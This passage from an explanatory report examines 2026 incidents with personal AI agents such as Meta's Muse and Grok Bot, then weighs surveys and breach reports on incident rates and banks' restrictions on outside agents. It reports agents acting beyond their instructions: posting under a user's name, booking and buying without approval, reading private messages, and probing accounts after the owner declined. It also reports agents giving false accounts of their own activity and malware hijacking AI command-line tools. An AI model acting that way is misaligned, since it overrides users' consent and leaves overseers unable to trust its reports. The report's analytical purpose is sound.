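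The permission to share an address does not explain Muse's other actions. Robb also complained that Muse had accepted a low offer without asking him, and he had not told it to say that he was at home. NDTV Profit points out that the screenshots do not show why the agent made these decisions. Meta was reportedly examining the case at the end of September.

Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. The rule was sensible, but Yue's experience suggests that he should not rely on a chat message to enforce it. The rule would also do nothing to protect the next buyer, who has no control over the agent's permissions. Telling buyers that they are dealing with an agent would at least give them a reason to confirm the appointment with a person.

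### Instructions taken too far

Agents sometimes treat a request for information as a request for action. Gizmodo describes an engineer at Meta who asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer under the engineer's name. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed sensitive company and user data for about two hours to employees who were not cleared to see it. Jason Yeh similarly complained that he had asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations and it booked one.

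It is harder to tell whether an agent has misunderstood a broad instruction. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said in February that he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. Luo said he had not explicitly asked for this and that the profile did not represent him well. The agent arguably did what he told it to, but most people would expect to be asked before being put on a dating site.

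The best safeguard against a misunderstanding is for the agent to say what it is about to do and wait for an answer. The engineer at Meta would probably have refused if the agent had said it would post under their name. Users would soon tire of being asked before every search, so agents should ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing, contacting a stranger or spending money.

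### Signal messages and permissions granted at setup

In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, Meta's AI agent. The Straits Times published the investigation as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse's setup on Android phones had by default given it permission to read notifications, which can include the text of incoming messages.

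Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it read them in the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it relied on permissions from its setup and bypassed the "Connector" tool that users normally use to link apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

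IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that the findings did not suggest anyone had broken Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but Muse could read the message once the recipient's phone displayed it.

The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee said she had not asked for anything. The tests therefore confirm that Muse had access, but they don't show how often it uses that access unprompted. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. "Isolated incidents" may be a fair description of the unprompted reminders, but it is a poor description of the access, which the testers reproduced on two operating systems.

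Roberts and the employee could both be right about the permission. She may have accepted a request during setup without realising that "notifications" included her sister's messages. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* likewise notes that Muse did not break through any barrier in the tests and only used access the user had given it.

Asking the agent to confirm its plans might not prevent this, because the agent may not treat reading a message as an action that needs approval. The permission has to be narrower or clearer. The setup screen could state that Muse can read messages from other apps, and the phone could ask again the first time Muse reads one from Signal.

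On 16 November, Apple changed the permissions in a test version of macOS to separate accessibility tools from broader control of the computer. Reuters judged that this effectively closed the route it had found on the Mac. But according to IBTimes UK, Apple said permissions already granted would remain in effect, so existing Muse users may have to withdraw theirs. Signal has also begun to block screenshots of its app.

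An agent with permission to read email can also read any login codes that arrive there. Instinct reportedly used one it found in a user's inbox. Someone who connects a mailbox so an agent can answer emails may not expect this, and a filter like the one Meta built for Muse is meant to prevent it.

### The dispute over a journalist's messages

Two months before the Reuters investigation, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., accused Muse of reading his private messages. He had been discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested the topic for an article. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he then found that Muse was copying his Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462. Aten said he had not turned on Full Disk Access, the macOS setting a program needs to read this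 database.

Punto Informatico reported that more than 187,000 messages had been uploaded to the cloud, but the row number shows only how far through the Mac's database the copying had got. It would be higher than the number of messages copied if Muse had started partway through or if the database skipped the rows of deleted messages. It also doesn't show how much had reached Meta's servers.

Meta denied that Muse could have read the messages without permission. Andy Stone, a vice-president of communications, said a user must turn on both Full Disk Access and Muse's optional connection to Messages, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. David Singleton added that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections.

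An independent test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac app to try to read the Messages database. His app, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox, but macOS still blocked it. When he tried to reach the database through another program that had Full Disk Access, macOS displayed a permission request that Aten would have noticed.

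Reece tested his own computer, however, and could not check how Aten's had been set up. He admits it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Aten may have granted access and forgotten, or Muse may have found a route Reece did not try. The first explanation seems more likely, because the second would mean that one of macOS's main privacy protections had failed. Aten still says the setting was off.

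The Reuters tests make Meta's denial look less complete than it did in September. They showed that Muse could read messages in another app by taking screenshots, without the usual connection. This might explain how Muse had information about what Aten was discussing, but not why it was working through the database. A record of the Mac's permissions and Muse's activity that day might settle the matter, but neither side appears to have published one.

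### Bank balances that belonged to nobody, or to somebody else

Some of the posts Reuters reviewed raised a different worry, that Muse was mixing up its users. A Meta employee who used it for weather and tide reports received an unrequested message with the balances of two bank accounts, exact to the cent. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him another person's details. Others received messages about childcare they had not requested or orders they had not placed. Muse offered to write to a seller about a coffee table for one employee, then told him it had used details of a delivery that did not seem to be his, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026).

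Roberts said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with the problem. In early November, a member of the Muse team said that Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent things to say when it did. The inventions tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and included bitcoin balances.

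This is plausible, because a model that must send a message but has nothing to report may well produce something false. Meta also keeps each user's agent on a separate virtual machine, which should make mix-ups rare. But Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Their precision doesn't settle the question, because a model can invent exact amounts. Meta could check by looking for the figures in the material the agent had received before it wrote the message. If they weren't there, the model made them up.

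Meta's assurance that it has fixed the problem deserves some caution. In late September, a member of the same team attributed a similar user report to a temporary glitch that Meta had resolved that day, but the employee posted about the bank balances in November.

Some Meta employees reported losing money. One said Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, which would have cost him more than $8,000 extra over a year if he had not noticed. The employees had no obvious reason to embarrass their employer, but their accounts come secondhand through Reuters and Ars Technica, and the posts don't show whether they got their money back. Meta told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*.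 Customers may therefore have fewer or different problems.

Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what its agent, Muse, does. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, thinks the company that releases an agent should be responsible. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, he compares the company to the owner of a dog that bites someone. Who is held responsible affects safety as well as fairness, because Meta would have a stronger reason to make Muse ask first if it had to refund every unwanted booking.

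### Grok Bot's background checks

In November, the security company NewCore reported that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts had made 31 requests over five days for data that nobody had asked them to look at. The bots tried to open Google Calendar, Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion, but none of the requests succeeded. NewCore routes its employees' agents through a gateway that holds each request until the owner approves it on a phone, and rejects it if the owner doesn't answer within three minutes.

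NewCore sells this gateway. Its press release, *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), presents the gateway as the only reason anyone noticed the requests, a claim that could help sell the product. Outside evidence confirms that Grok Bot has a proactive feature. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes an update page on which the maker, SpaceXAI (many reports still call it xAI), tells administrators how to turn off "Proactive messages". However, the evidence for the number and timing of the requests still comes only from NewCore's own logs.

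Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* reports that the first employee asked the bot about his calendar, and a few hours later it tried to open the calendar again on its own. NewCore then set up a second bot to see whether this would recur. On the fourth day, the second bot's owner gave it some real work and turned down four offers to schedule regular tasks. The bot replied that it would set nothing up and would stop offering. At 7:46 the next morning, it tried to open his calendar, then his email and other accounts.

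The owner turned down the bot's offers of recurring check-ins, according to Buzzarena's account and NewCore's press release. Several headlines reported this less precisely, saying he had told the bot four times to stop. The difference matters because the requests came from a separate, built-in feature. SpaceXAI's support staff told NewCore that Grok Bot periodically looks through connected services for useful things to do, and that there was no way to turn this off. The bot may therefore have scheduled nothing, as promised, while the feature kept running. After saying no four times, the owner would reasonably have expected it to stop, so the fault lies mainly with the product's design.

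The company gave users little warning. According to El Badil's *روبوت «غروك بوت» ينفذ أفعالاً مرفوضة*, a small notice about automatic cycles appeared during setup and vanished in less than a minute, and the documentation did not say the checks could reach connected apps. NewCore contacted support on 4 November. About a week later, a switch appeared that lets team administrators turn off the checks, which are on by default.

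According to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, all 31 requests were attempts to read data, although the connected apps also allowed the bot to send email or post on Slack. El Badil reports that the bot always asked before making changes. The requests failed because of NewCore's unusual setup, so similar requests have presumably succeeded for customers without a gateway. Many of those customers would find this harmless or even welcome, since OpenAI openly offers the same kind of background reading in Dots. Companies could reasonably offer background reading as an option that is off by default.

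Grok Bot has also shared data that it was allowed to read. In October, a technology executive who had connected it to his bank account found his banking details in a company Slack channel, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. He needed a limit on where the bot could send his data, because blocking it from reading those details would have meant giving up its banking features.

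### When the agent's own account is false

The second NewCore employee asked his Grok Bot what it had been doing. It consulted its history and answered that it had not touched his accounts and had been idle overnight. NewCore's logs recorded twelve requests that morning. The background checks ran on the company's servers and left no trace in the history the bot consulted. This can explain its answer without deception, but the bot should have said that its history might be incomplete.

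According to Meta, Muse also gave Aten a false explanation. It told him it had learned of his conversation from notifications on his Mac, which Singleton said was inaccurate. Reece agreed that Muse had made the explanation up. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of the real one, and the user may not be able to tell the difference.

An agent's confession is no more reliable than its denial. Bot Mutiny quotes Muse as writing "I never asked for consent" after the failed keyboard sale. If that statement referred to the address, it was false, because Muse had asked, and anyone who believed it would have blamed Meta for the wrong mistake.

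Better instructions to the agent would not solve this. The user needs a log of everything the agent does, including failed attempts and background activity. The software that carries out each action should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. A log can show what happened and which permission allowed it, but it does not prevent unwanted actions. Meta offers users a record of Muse's activity, and its value in a case like Aten's would depend on whether it covers what the Mac app reads.

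### Why tests of agents differ from daily use

During tests in 2026, agents built on models from several leading developers also broke into, or tried to break into, outside organisations' systems. These events show that current models can act far beyond their instructions, but testers often create conditions that a personal agent rarely meets. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes one October experiment in which testers gave agents an impossible task, often told them to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up" and in some runs connected them to the internet. The testers wanted to see whether the agents would misbehave under pressure, so the results do not show how often agents would misbehave during everyday tasks such as booking a haircut.

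Consumer products also have limits that a test may leave out, such as requiring approval before a purchase. Ordinary requests can still be impossible, for example when a concert has sold out, and an agent might then try something its user would not want. In the one such case in Meta's internal posts, the agent did too little instead. An employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly, and Paul reports that it stopped checking after about 15 minutes.

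## Surveys and counts of agent incidents

Yue's deleted emails and Robb's failed keyboard sale show how an agent can go wrong, but not how often. Many warnings suggest a frequency by quoting a survey about companies' agents. In that survey, 65% of organisations reported an incident related to AI agents within a year, and 82% found agents they had not known about.

### The 65% and the 82%

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security research, announced both figures on 21 April. It surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

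In the survey, 82% of respondents reported that their enterprise had discovered a previously unknown AI agent in the past year. The announcement's headline says instead that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but an agent is no longer unknown once it has been discovered. A company that searches carefully will also discover more agents, so the figure may partly reflect good monitoring. The agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for language models (47%). Staff had probably built many of them for a work task, so they differ considerably from a personal assistant such as Muse.

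The 65% is harder to interpret because neither the press release nor the summary page for the full report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), defines an incident or gives the wording of the question. The press release also says that no respondent reported "zero material business impact", which is odd because security teams routinely record incidents that do no damage. Either the question covered only incidents with consequences, or the list of consequences was very broad. The second seems likely, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that the list included "unintended actions in business processes", which 41% selected.

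Other consequences were data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%), but accounts differ on what these are percentages of. According to the payments news site The Paypers, they are shares of the organisations that had incidents, which would mean that about 40% of all the organisations surveyed had data exposed and about 23% lost money. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) instead describes the 61% as a share of incidents. If so, the figure doesn't show how many organisations had data exposed, because one organisation may have had several incidents.

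Respondents in January 2026 were reporting on the previous year. OpenClaw had existed for about two months of it, and Muse, Grok Bot and Dots had not been released, so the 65% figure can't measure the danger of any of these products.

### Four surveys, four definitions

Five days before it published the Token survey, the Cloud Security Alliance published a lower figure. In its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, whose researchers attacked the Atlas browser, sponsored this earlier survey.

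Chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points if both surveys had sampled the same population at random. Companies may have adopted more agents in the months between the surveys, or different kinds of people may have answered. The wording may also matter, because "security incident" is a narrower term than "incident". Two surveys on AI more generally used even broader terms. One was by Okta, which sells software that controls who can sign in to company systems. Korte (2026) describes the other in *IT leaders say they can see 'shadow AI.'*, written for the business software company Freshworks.

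| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Okta | 292 executives | An AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to AI agents | 65% |
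| Korte | IT leaders at mid-sized companies | "Negative incidents" from unapproved AI tools | 86% |

The definition of "incident" can greatly affect a survey's results. In an invented example, 65 of 100 firms report an incident involving an agent. At 30 of them, someone found an unregistered agent. At 18, an agent tried to exceed its permissions and failed. Staff corrected an agent's mistake at ten firms, employees saw a colleague's confidential file at five, and only two firms lost money.

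| Definition of an incident | Firms affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Any problem involving an agent | 65 |
| An agent did or attempted something unauthorised or wrong | 35 |
| An agent's action had an actual effect | 17 |
| Confidential data reached the wrong person, or the firm lost money | 7 |
| The firm lost money | 2 |

All five results describe the same firms in the same year. The example is not an estimate of what produced the 65%. Far more than two in 100 organisations in the Token survey reported financial losses, although respondents could have counted the hours staff spent on repairs as a loss.

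Real cases are just as hard to classify. NewCore's gateway stopped 31 requests from two Grok Bots. A survey could count these as 31 incidents, as two, or as none because the bots obtained nothing.

Sponsors can also overstate the results. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said their agents never did. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 8%, including people who may have answered "rarely" or "don't know".

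### Confident executives and unapproved tools

Another popular comparison, from Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), is that 90% of executives are confident in their oversight of AI while 52% of employees use AI tools without approval. The research firm Apprize360 surveyed the 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March 2026.

Okta published its survey questions. Executives rated their confidence in their organisation's "visibility into AI tools". Workers said whether they had "ever used an AI tool for work" without explicit approval from their IT or security team. The 52% would therefore include anyone who had used a chatbot for work once without approval, while 24% said they used unapproved tools regularly. The 52% is a share of workers who had used AI at work in the previous three months, not of all employees. It also depends on the mix of countries surveyed, as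 the figure was 67% in the United States and 31% in France.

Okta treats the two percentages as proof that executives are overconfident. The executives may be overconfident, but Okta does not say that they and the workers came from the same companies. Executives can also know that their staff use unapproved tools. In the Freshworks survey, 92% of IT leaders claimed full visibility and 71% acknowledged that unapproved use was common. Korte calls this a contradiction, but leaders who know about unapproved use have at least some visibility.

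Neither of Okta's two questions was specifically about agents, so an executive could have reported a security issue or close call because someone pasted a customer list into a chatbot. Elsewhere, the questionnaire gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent. Okta nevertheless asks readers to imagine OpenClaw running on employees' machines "for nefarious purposes". It then writes that this is "all too real" for many organisations, and cites the 58% of executives who reported an issue or close call.

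Of the workers surveyed, 16% had given an AI tool login credentials or passwords in the previous six months. This suggests that many people would give a personal agent the credentials it needs to act on their accounts, whether or not their employer had approved it.

### From firms to agents

Even a survey with a precise definition of an incident would measure the share of firms affected, not the risk of using one agent. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A firm with ten agents then has about a 1% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with 1,050 agents has about a 65% chance. If most firms had around 1,050 agents, a survey would find about 65% of them affected, although about 99.9% of the agents had caused no incident.

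The share of firms affected can also rise while agents become safer. If the risk per agent halved and each firm had four times as many agents, the firm with 1,050 agents would have 4,200, and its chance of an incident would rise to about 88%.

Results for company agents are weak evidence about a consumer's agent for other reasons too. A company agent may serve hundreds of people and have access to a customer database, so one mistake can do more damage. But companies supervise their agents more closely. In the Token survey, 53% of respondents let agents act alone only on low-risk tasks and had people review the rest. A consumer has no security team and may have connected a bank account to the agent. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate the risk to a Muse user.

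### What the breach reports record

Breach reports rely more on actual cases than on IT managers' memories. Three large ones appeared in 2026, but none gives a separate total for incidents involving agents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from almost 100 contributors. *M-Trends 2026* draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* summarises a study of breached companies.

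| Report | Basis | Where an agent incident would appear | Most relevant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches | Under one of seven general kinds of action, such as hacking or error | Employees' use of unapproved AI appeared often in data-loss records |
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 | Under a general way in, such as a software flaw or stolen credentials | Malware used AI tools it found on a victim's computer |
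| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered breaches | Under attacks on AI models or applications | About one in five reported such an attack |

Verizon defines its terms most strictly. An incident compromises the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information, and a breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. Potential exposure doesn't count as a breach, so some of the "data exposure" in the Token survey might not qualify. But Verizon's cases end on 31 October 2025, shortly before Steinberger first published OpenClaw, so they can't show whether personal agents cause breaches.

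Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that employees' use of AI services without permission had become the third most common insider action without malicious intent in its data-loss records. Employees most often sent source code. This is the closest Verizon's data comes to agent incidents. It is evidence that employees send company data to outside AI services, but not that an agent then misused it.

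Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI". Its insider-threat category, which made up 6% of the cases where investigators could identify how the attacker got in, covers only people, so an incident involving an agent misled by a criminal would have to be counted in another category.

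One of Mandiant's investigations involved an AI tool on the victim's side. Attackers had tampered with a software package so that it installed QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. QUIETVAULT checked whether the computer had AI tools that run from the command line and, if it found any, gave them a prepared instruction to search for configuration files. It also tried to collect access tokens and publish them on GitHub. The attack turned a user's own AI tool into a confused deputy, but the malware was already on the computer and might have found the files without the tool.

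The IBM study comes closest to evidence of loss from prompt injection. Organisations that suffered such attacks on their AI models or applications lost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. IBM's summary omits the number of cases behind the prompt injection average, which a few expensive incidents could have skewed. The average could also include attacks on systems that are not agents, such as customer service chatbots.

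The one-in-five figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so it can't be applied to companies in general. Among those reporting an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it, while only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures use the same definition of access controls, about 31% of the organisations without them reported such an attack, compared with 4% of those with them. This large difference supports the firms that recommend limiting access. Part of it may be due to hindsight, since a company that has just suffered an attack is more likely to judge its controls inadequate.

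### Incident databases, insurers and the police

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's collect reports about all kinds of AI. They help researchers find cases, including Yue's, but their totals depend heavily on what journalists cover. Journalists will report that an agent deleted the email of a safety director at Meta, but they usually won't report the same incident when it happens to someone less prominent.

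Security vendors also keep lists of incidents. PointGuard AI's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, an article about the Token survey, cites the company's own incident tracker as further evidence of a growing problem. The list could be growing because agents are becoming more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because PointGuard AI is finding more of the cases.

Insurance claims would be better evidence of loss, because an insurer has a reason to verify a loss before paying. They would still exclude uninsured people and losses too small to claim. Police fraud statistics could include uninsured people, but they are generally organized by type of deception. If a hidden instruction led someone's agent to pay a false invoice, the victim would probably report invoice fraud, perhaps without knowing that the agent had been misled. Verizon receives cases from police forces, insurance brokers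 and reinsurers, but it sorts them into the same seven kinds of action as its other cases.

### Errors in both directions

Some counts are too high because they include the same event more than once. Yue's case is in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's database, so adding their totals would count it twice.

People can also overstate figures when they repeat them. Verizon reports in its summary that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", but its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), applies the 45% to "unapproved" use. Verizon also found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, not counting those due to error or misuse. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) attached the 31% to AI-assisted attacks in its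 headline, and Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) made a similar mistake. Verizon had warned that AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster, but the 31% includes all breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not AI played a part.

Survey sponsors have an interest in high figures. Zenity, for example, advertises its survey as data that security leaders can use to argue for spending on agent security. A sponsor that helps write the questionnaire can influence how broadly it defines an incident, even if no one falsifies the answers.

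Other errors make counts too low. Users may not notice a theft, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of companies could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 business leaders, 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Only 16% of respondents in the Zenity survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. The sponsors of these surveys sell monitoring products, so the figures may also overstate the problem, but the Grok Bot whose history omitted its own requests also suggests that agent activity can go unnoticed.

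Many countries require companies to report certain leaks of personal data, but a person whose agent books the wrong holiday flat doesn't have to report it, and the agent's maker can usually settle the complaint without telling the public.

These errors may not cancel out, because they affect different kinds of incidents. Broad definitions mostly add minor events, such as the discovery of an unregistered agent, while missing logs and unaware victims mostly hide data thefts, which can be serious. The published counts could therefore include far too many incidents and still omit many of the worst ones. They probably also overrepresent unauthorised actions relative to attacks, because a user soon notices an unwanted booking on a bank statement.

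### What a rate would require

To calculate an incident rate, researchers would need to know how many agents were active, not how many were downloaded, and how long each was in use. They would also need to know what the agents were allowed to do, as the following invented example shows.

| What the agent may do | Agents active for a year | Confirmed losses | Losses per 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
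| Read mail and files only | 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Also make payments | 500,000 | 50 | 10 |
| All agents | 2,500,000 | 60 | 2.4 |

The overall rate of 2.4 is almost five times the first group's rate and about a quarter of the second's. It would rise if more users allowed payments, even if no agent became less safe.

For counts of agent incidents to be comparable, everyone who reports them would have to use the same definition. Verizon's distinction between an incident and a confirmed breach is a good start, but it was designed for information security. A definition for agents would also need a separate category for unauthorised actions, such as unwanted purchases, and a rule for failed attempts.

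Finally, someone would have to confirm the reported losses and look for those that users had missed. If auditors checked the logs and bank records of 10,000 randomly chosen users, with their consent, and found four losses in a year, the estimated rate would be four in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to ten in 10,000. If users had reported only one of the four, that would suggest that complaints reveal roughly a quarter of losses, though four cases are too few to be sure. If the auditors found no losses, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in 10,000.

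No single company holds all of this information. Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI can count their active agents and see what permissions users have granted. Banks can see which payments customers dispute, but may not know whether an agent made them. The single-use card numbers that Muse can use for purchases might help connect the two sets of records. For OpenClaw, researchers would have to recruit a group of users and follow them over time.

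## Banks, governments and app makers that restrict personal agents

In 2026, governments, banks and app makers had to decide whether to allow personal agents, though nobody had the information to calculate a rate of harm. China restricted OpenClaw in March, several large American banks refused access to outside agents in October, and the messaging app Signal tried to hide its users' chats from AI in November.

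### China's two policies

The Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. It was concerned that agents might delete or leak data without permission and that they used too much energy. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and companies such as Tencent announced services based on it.

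These policies conflict less than they seem. An entrepreneur who tries OpenClaw on a spare laptop mainly risks his own files, while a clerk at a state bank risks other people's. Shea-Blymyer reasoned similarly when he said he was glad hobbyists were trying OpenClaw before large companies did.

The fear of deleted data was reasonable, since Summer Yue's agent had started deleting her email only weeks earlier. But that fear isn't evidence that agents had deleted anything in Chinese offices. The complaint about energy has nothing to do with security, so the restriction was not purely a judgement about OpenClaw's safety.

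### What the banks had seen

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. He warned that there "could be thousands" of rogue agents, which is a prediction, not a report of an incident. ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) adds that he called the bank "not against agents or for agents" and said it uses them internally.

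Other banks announced their own limits within about ten days.

| Bank | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Blocked | Read-only access through approved data-sharing companies |
| Citi | Not permitted | Limited read-only access through approved companies |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Is developing connections that cannot move money |
| Bank of America | Limited | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
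| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Uses agents internally under human oversight |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed | Makes the customer responsible for what the agent does |

On 22 October, Axios published an account of what the banks had seen. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said that many of the cases involved customers who had given an agent their username and password. She had also found apparent cases of agents acting without approval, such as one that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. But she said the agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley, which had begun to block outside agents, said it had not seen any rogue ones on its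 platforms.

The reports often called this activity "unauthorised", which could mean without the bank's permission or without the customer's. A customer who asks Muse to check a balance has authorised it, even if the bank's terms require people to log in themselves. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said most of the activity Axios described was of this kind and was "in no way cyberattacks". The complaint call is different because the customer had not approved it, but the reports don't give the number of such cases.

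Schwab came closest to giving a figure. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. He did not consider the number high. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, by the law firm Hunton, describes these as attempts to move clients' money. Gulf News describes them as login attempts, which could include many by agents that customers had only asked to check a balance.

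Schwab's count also covers only the agents it recognised, so any that passed for a person would be missing. Banks do detect some agents, so National Law Review overstates the problem when it says that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer.

### Security, liability and deposits

Banks have a good security reason to object to shared passwords. An agent that signs in with the customer's password can do everything the customer can, and the bank can't give it a lower spending limit or keep a separate record of its actions. Anyone who steals the password from the agent's maker gets the same access. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, said that sharing passwords "is not secure", and the bank had opposed the practice long before Muse existed.

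Read-only access usually goes through a company such as Plaid, which passes information from the bank to other apps. This keeps the agent from moving money. However, many users still share their bank login by giving it to Plaid, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

Liability is a separate concern. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Wells Fargo hasn't blocked agents, but has introduced new terms that protect it from claims. These terms make an account safer only if they deter the customer from connecting an agent.

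The banks also have deposits to protect. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is a worst case, because people would still keep some money in those accounts to pay bills.

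JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents but is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which automatically moves customers' money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank also has a history of disputes over access to its customers' data, including one with Plaid in 2025 that ended in an agreement for paid access, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

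A bank can have a sound security reason for a policy and also profit from it, so none of this shows that security is a pretext. Both motives lead to the same policy for now, but they will be easier to tell apart once banks offer agents a secure way to make payments. If a bank then lets agents pay bills but not transfer savings to a rival, it is probably protecting its deposits.

Government has done little to settle the matter. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share account data free of charge with companies that customers had authorised, but a court stopped its enforcement and the regulator is now rewriting it. The new version may determine whether banks can charge for access and whether an agent counts as the customer's representative. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to The Paypers. They may lack the authority to do much about agents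 that manage bank accounts, though an agent that moves savings between banks acts rather like a deposit broker.

### Who pays when an agent overspends

Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that federal law does not protect people from losses when their agents overspend or misread instructions. He is largely right about overspending, but federal law protects users in some other cases.

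Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on a flight, and it spends $900. If it pays from a bank account or with a debit card, Regulation E applies. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a payment is unauthorised if someone without actual authority makes it and the customer receives no benefit. But the definition generally excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, so the $900 payment would count as authorised.

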